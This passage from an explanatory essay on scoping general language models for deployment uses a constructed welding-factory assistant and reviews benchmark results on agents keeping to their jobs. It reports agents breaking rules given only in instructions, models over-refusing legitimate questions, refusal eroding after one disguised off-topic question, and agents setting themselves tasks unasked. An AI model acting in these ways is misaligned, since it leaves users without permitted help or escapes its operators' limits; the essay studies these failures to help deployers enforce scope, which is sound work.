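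Aluminium welds can also be outside the camera system's domain, but the job sheet identifies them. No sensor or job sheet identifies a question unrelated to weld repair. Something has to understand the question first, usually the same model whose limits are in doubt.

### A risk assessment for each application

In March 2023, Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and she posted the paper as a preprint in June 2026. She argues that nobody can assess such a model's risks in the abstract, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. She wants separate assessments even where the same risk recurs across uses, because its causes and consequences can differ.

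Her version of the ODD describes an application under five headings:

- the application itself, such as health or manufacturing
- the users and other people involved, including the nine "human in the loop" roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish
- the attack surface, or "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the screen
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
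- the organisation's assets, such as data, computers and money

Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. They rate every hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One of Khlaaf's own entries concerns a skin cancer classifier. The last column applies the same headings to factory B's assistant.

| Field | Khlaaf's entry | Factory B's assistant (constructed) |
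|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups of people | The training text contains little about welding in some operators' first language |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | An operator asks about a cracked weld in that language |
| Application | Human health | Manufacturing |
| User | End user | Line operator |
| Attack surface | Training data | Training data |
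| Protected characteristic | Race | Language |
| Asset | Data | Finished parts |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign | A wrong repair leaves a weak weld |
| Risk index | 2B | Unknown until someone tests it |

The index 2B means the hazard is critical and probable. Both ratings are open to argument. A missed skin cancer can kill, and Khlaaf's definition of "catastrophic" includes death, so another assessor might have chosen 1. The B is harder to check because she explicitly leaves estimating likelihood to later work. Elsewhere she gives "occasional" a range from one in 1,000 to one in 10. If the assistant answered 1,000 questions a day, that category would cover anywhere from one to 100 harmful answers a day.

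An error rate is easier to estimate for a narrow application. Factory B could collect 299 repair questions in the operator's language and have a bilingual inspector check the answers. If all were right, the error rate on questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. Nobody could draw a similar sample of everything people might ask a general model.

Khlaaf's example is a narrow classifier, so it doesn't show how the method would work for a general model. Her headings also seem better suited to finding hazards than to defining a system's scope. The assistant can't determine from "manufacturing" and "end user" whether to translate the tax letter.

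*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) gives a list for AI systems in general that is closer to a driving ODD. The list includes the physical and digital environment, location, data sources, tasks, types of user interaction and technical limits such as response time. The paper also ties the domain to the specific application and says a system should warn the user or decline when an input is rare or absent in its training data. Deployers can seldom check whether an input is rare or absent for a language model, because few of them can inspect the training data. A question about repairs may also closely resemble text in the training data even though the manual with the right answer was not included.

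### When a provider offers a system for everything

A company that sells a general-purpose system in the EU may not be able to leave its intended purpose unspecified. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This would apply particularly if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The system would then count as high-risk.

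On this reading, an assistant that a company advertises for "any office task" would be high-risk, because sorting job applications is an office task and the AI Act lists it as a high-risk use. Marketing that promoted this use would outweigh a ban in the terms of service, as with the weld vendor's brochure.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them, and warns that it "may set a high bar". Another firm, Hogan Lovells, calls it a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules. The final version could be milder.

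The rule would give providers a reason to state what a product is for. But nearly every capable language model can sort job applications, so the classification would depend mostly on how the provider describes the product. Two companies selling the same model could have different duties because one described it more carefully, even though customers of either could use it to sort applications. A customer who did so despite a clear exclusion could become the provider under Article 25.

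Technical standards don't yet fill the gap. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

### How deployers narrow a general model

Companies that deploy agents usually restrict them heavily. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About 70% used an existing model without retraining it, so most of the restrictions came from written instructions and the surrounding software. Just over half served the company's own employees. Interviewees said they started with employees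 because mistakes had milder consequences and someone was more likely to catch them.

The survey probably over-represents the researchers' professional contacts, and it ended in autumn 2025. Agents can work alone for much longer now, so the ten-step figure may be out of date. Teams gave up some capability to keep control, and that reason for the limit may be less dated.

#### Limits on tools and data

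Factory B can list every action its assistant may take, even though it can't list every question the assistant may receive. Suppose the lookup tool accepts one weld number at a time and returns the record without the welder's name. The assistant then can't answer the manager's question about flagged welds, however the manager phrases it, because the model never receives the names.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies how far such restrictions can go. One example is an airline agent that must not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. If the rule is only in the agent's instructions, the agent sometimes cancels the flight anyway. Having the cancellation tool check the date prevents this.

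They examined 126 rules for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and found that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with a simple check. When the agents had only written instructions, they broke such rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The program checks stopped these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. A blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try something permitted, which may explain the improvement. A language model wrote the rules for medical records, so a real hospital's rules might be harder to enforce.

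The other 26% of rules concern matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This check is enforceable, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

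#### Instructions to refuse

Restricting tools doesn't stop the assistant from translating the tax letter, since translation needs no tool. To prevent this, most deployers tell the model to refuse anything outside its job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, each with one job, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant questions within its job, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions rewritten to look like part of the job.

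| Model | Accepted in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |

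If a is the acceptance rate and r is the average of the two refusal rates, the combined score is

2ar / (a + r)

This harmonic mean is high only if both rates are high, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. But it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite have almost the same score, although GPT-4o mini refused a third of legitimate questions and Flash-Lite answered most of the disguised ones.

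The share of off-topic questions also matters, as the defect rate does for welds. Suppose operators ask 10,000 questions, and 1% are off-topic, none of them disguised. At GPT-5's rates, the assistant would correctly refuse about 98 questions and wrongly refuse about 94, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes.

Refusal can also weaken during a conversation. In a test with a personnel assistant, the open model Llama 3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% after it had answered one. A deployer who tests one question at a time could miss this.

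Adding a reminder after each question to return to the instructions raised Llama 3.3's combined score from 54 to 95. But the same reminder made the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reject 63% of legitimate questions, up from 26%. A fix that works on one model therefore must be tested again before it is used on another.

The tests used harmless exam questions, so they measure whether a model keeps to its job but not how much damage it does when it fails. All six models in the table are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The disguised questions matter most for an assistant open to the public. At factory B, where operators have little reason to trick the assistant, the plain questions are a better guide.

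A separate detector could check whether each request is within the agent's scope before the model answers. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes learning the normal pattern of a model's internal activity from in-scope requests alone, then scoring how far the activity for each new request departs from that pattern. The deployer therefore doesn't need to collect off-topic examples. However, an out-of-scope request may still produce activity that looks normal.

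Besides refusing, a workplace agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) may ask for clarification, admit that it lacks the information, or stop. If an operator asks about a crack without giving the type of steel, the agent should ask for it, since a refusal would not get the weld repaired.

### Do general test scores predict local results?

Buyers often choose a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark rankings are a poor guide to deployment. It reports a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers published one ranking and later scored some of the agents on hidden tasks.

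A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For planning the work, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams, and hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out the work, it was −0.13 among 13 teams. With so few teams, the true value could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so this result doesn't show that the public ranking was useless. The hidden tasks were also a test, and a real factory could differ from both the public and hidden tasks.

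Patel and colleagues cite other work in which rankings on six different benchmarks had correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. The software around the model also affects performance. In a small trial with ten maintenance scenarios, one model scored 50% to 68% when it looked up information once, and about 90% when it could search in several steps, which took around two minutes. The buyer could not have used a benchmark score for the model alone to predict which result to expect.

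Some results carry over better. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models on one mathematics benchmark and used those estimates to predict which questions each model would get right on another. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. Both benchmarks tested mathematics, so this provides little evidence about whether results would carry over from mathematics to weld repair.

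*Read and Ignore* (2026) compared agents in simulated public services with the same agents in an environment without that context. It measured how often an agent with no assigned task produced something or set itself a task. The context changed each model's rate more than it changed the models' ranking. If that holds for other measures, a buyer could use general scores to shortlist models but would have to measure the error rate locally. Similarly, the second Epic sepsis model still ranked patients well across hospitals, but each hospital needed its own threshold.

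Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used expert feedback or compared versions on live users instead of relying on formal benchmarks. Human judgement was the main form of evaluation for 74% of the deployed agents. Replacing the experts with a second language model is cheaper but less reliable. In one maintenance benchmark that Patel and colleagues describe, a model's agreement with other graders was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while human experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82.

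Factory B could build a local test from a few hundred real questions with answers from an experienced inspector. Patel and colleagues suggest useful variations, such as rewording a question, renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. If the assistant gives the right repair for "Station 4" but a different one for "Unit WS-04", another name for the same station, it has not really learned the task.

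### Does the domain belong to the model or the application?

There is a serious argument that an ODD means nothing for a general model. An ODD separates conditions that engineers have considered from those they haven't, and nobody can list the conditions for a system that accepts any text. A written limit such as "weld repair only" isn't a measurable boundary either, because the model has to interpret it, and Lei and colleagues' tests show that models interpret the same words differently. Ryan and McDermid's objection that a model's strengths may not follow human categories is also stronger when the categories cover everything people write about.

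Khlaaf accepts much of this argument but concludes that if nobody can define a domain for the model, it has to be defined for the application. Factory B's assistant has known users, one manual and two other tools, and an assessor can describe all of them.

Hong and colleagues' review of safety benchmarks supports her. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, while five of the 25 for agents with a specific job did. A narrow job therefore makes such rules possible but doesn't ensure that anyone writes them.

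Khlaaf's view seems right for an application with few tools and a clear task. It helps much less with an agent that can browse the web, run commands and control someone's computer, because such an agent is almost as general as the model it uses. Its owner can still reduce the damage it can do by limiting which files it opens and which actions it can take without approval. But those limits don't define a domain where anyone has shown that the agent works.

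Assessing each application separately can also miss faults that are too rare for any one deployer to notice. Suppose a flaw in a model causes one harmful answer in 100,000 requests. A company that makes 1,000 requests a month would expect to see it about once in eight years, while a thousand such companies would together see it about ten times a month. Only the model's maker, or someone else who collects reports from many deployers, could connect the cases. The domain can still be defined for each application, but some of the evidence about that application's safety has to come from elsewhere.

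### When the base model changes

An application's base model is the model it runs on, which the deployer often rents from another company. A new version can replace it while the instructions, tools, users and written domain stay the same, so a different model then interprets the same scope.

A model update can greatly improve a system, but a higher overall score can come with worse results on one measure. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in a customer service test, the share of runs that broke a safety or security rule fell from 52% to 20%. In tests by Lei and colleagues, GPT-5 had a higher combined score than GPT-4o mini (89 versus 77) but refused fewer disguised questions (63% versus 93%). If a deployer's main safety requirement was that the assistant stick to its job, an assistant upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 could have stopped meeting it.

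Even changing a setting can have unpredictable effects. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the combined score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model from 72 to 34 but raised that of the 30-billion-parameter version from 65 to 89.

There is little direct evidence from companies. Pan and colleagues report that instructions, software and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, so switching to a newer model can break a working process. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones. The impact analysis described earlier would divide the evidence at factory B roughly as follows.

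| Evidence about the assistant (constructed) | After a new base model |
|---|---|
| The lookup tool never returns a welder's name | Survives, because the check is outside the model |
| The assistant refuses 98% of off-topic questions | Falls |
| It answers 90% of repair questions correctly | Falls |
| Operators notice most wrong answers | Falls, because the new errors may be more convincing |
| The list of users and permitted tasks | Survives |

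The checks that carry over are still worth reviewing if the new model is more capable. For example, the ticket tool may be able to send a message to any address, which the old model never did. A permission that was harmless with one model may be dangerous with another that is better at finding ways to finish a task.

To retest the answers, factory B should give both versions the same questions and compare the results one by one. Suppose the old model gets 450 of 500 right and the new one gets 460. The new model may have corrected ten answers and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 45 and got 35 wrong that used to be right. Its accuracy is 92% either way, but in the second case 35 new errors will mislead operators who have learned which answers to trust. If any of those errors could lead to an unsafe repair, the factory should keep the old version until someone has fixed them.

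That is possible only if the factory controls when the model changes. The factory should record the exact model version in the assistant's scope, and its contract with the provider should require notice of updates. If the provider withdraws the old version before the tests are finished, the operators will have to go back to the printed manual.
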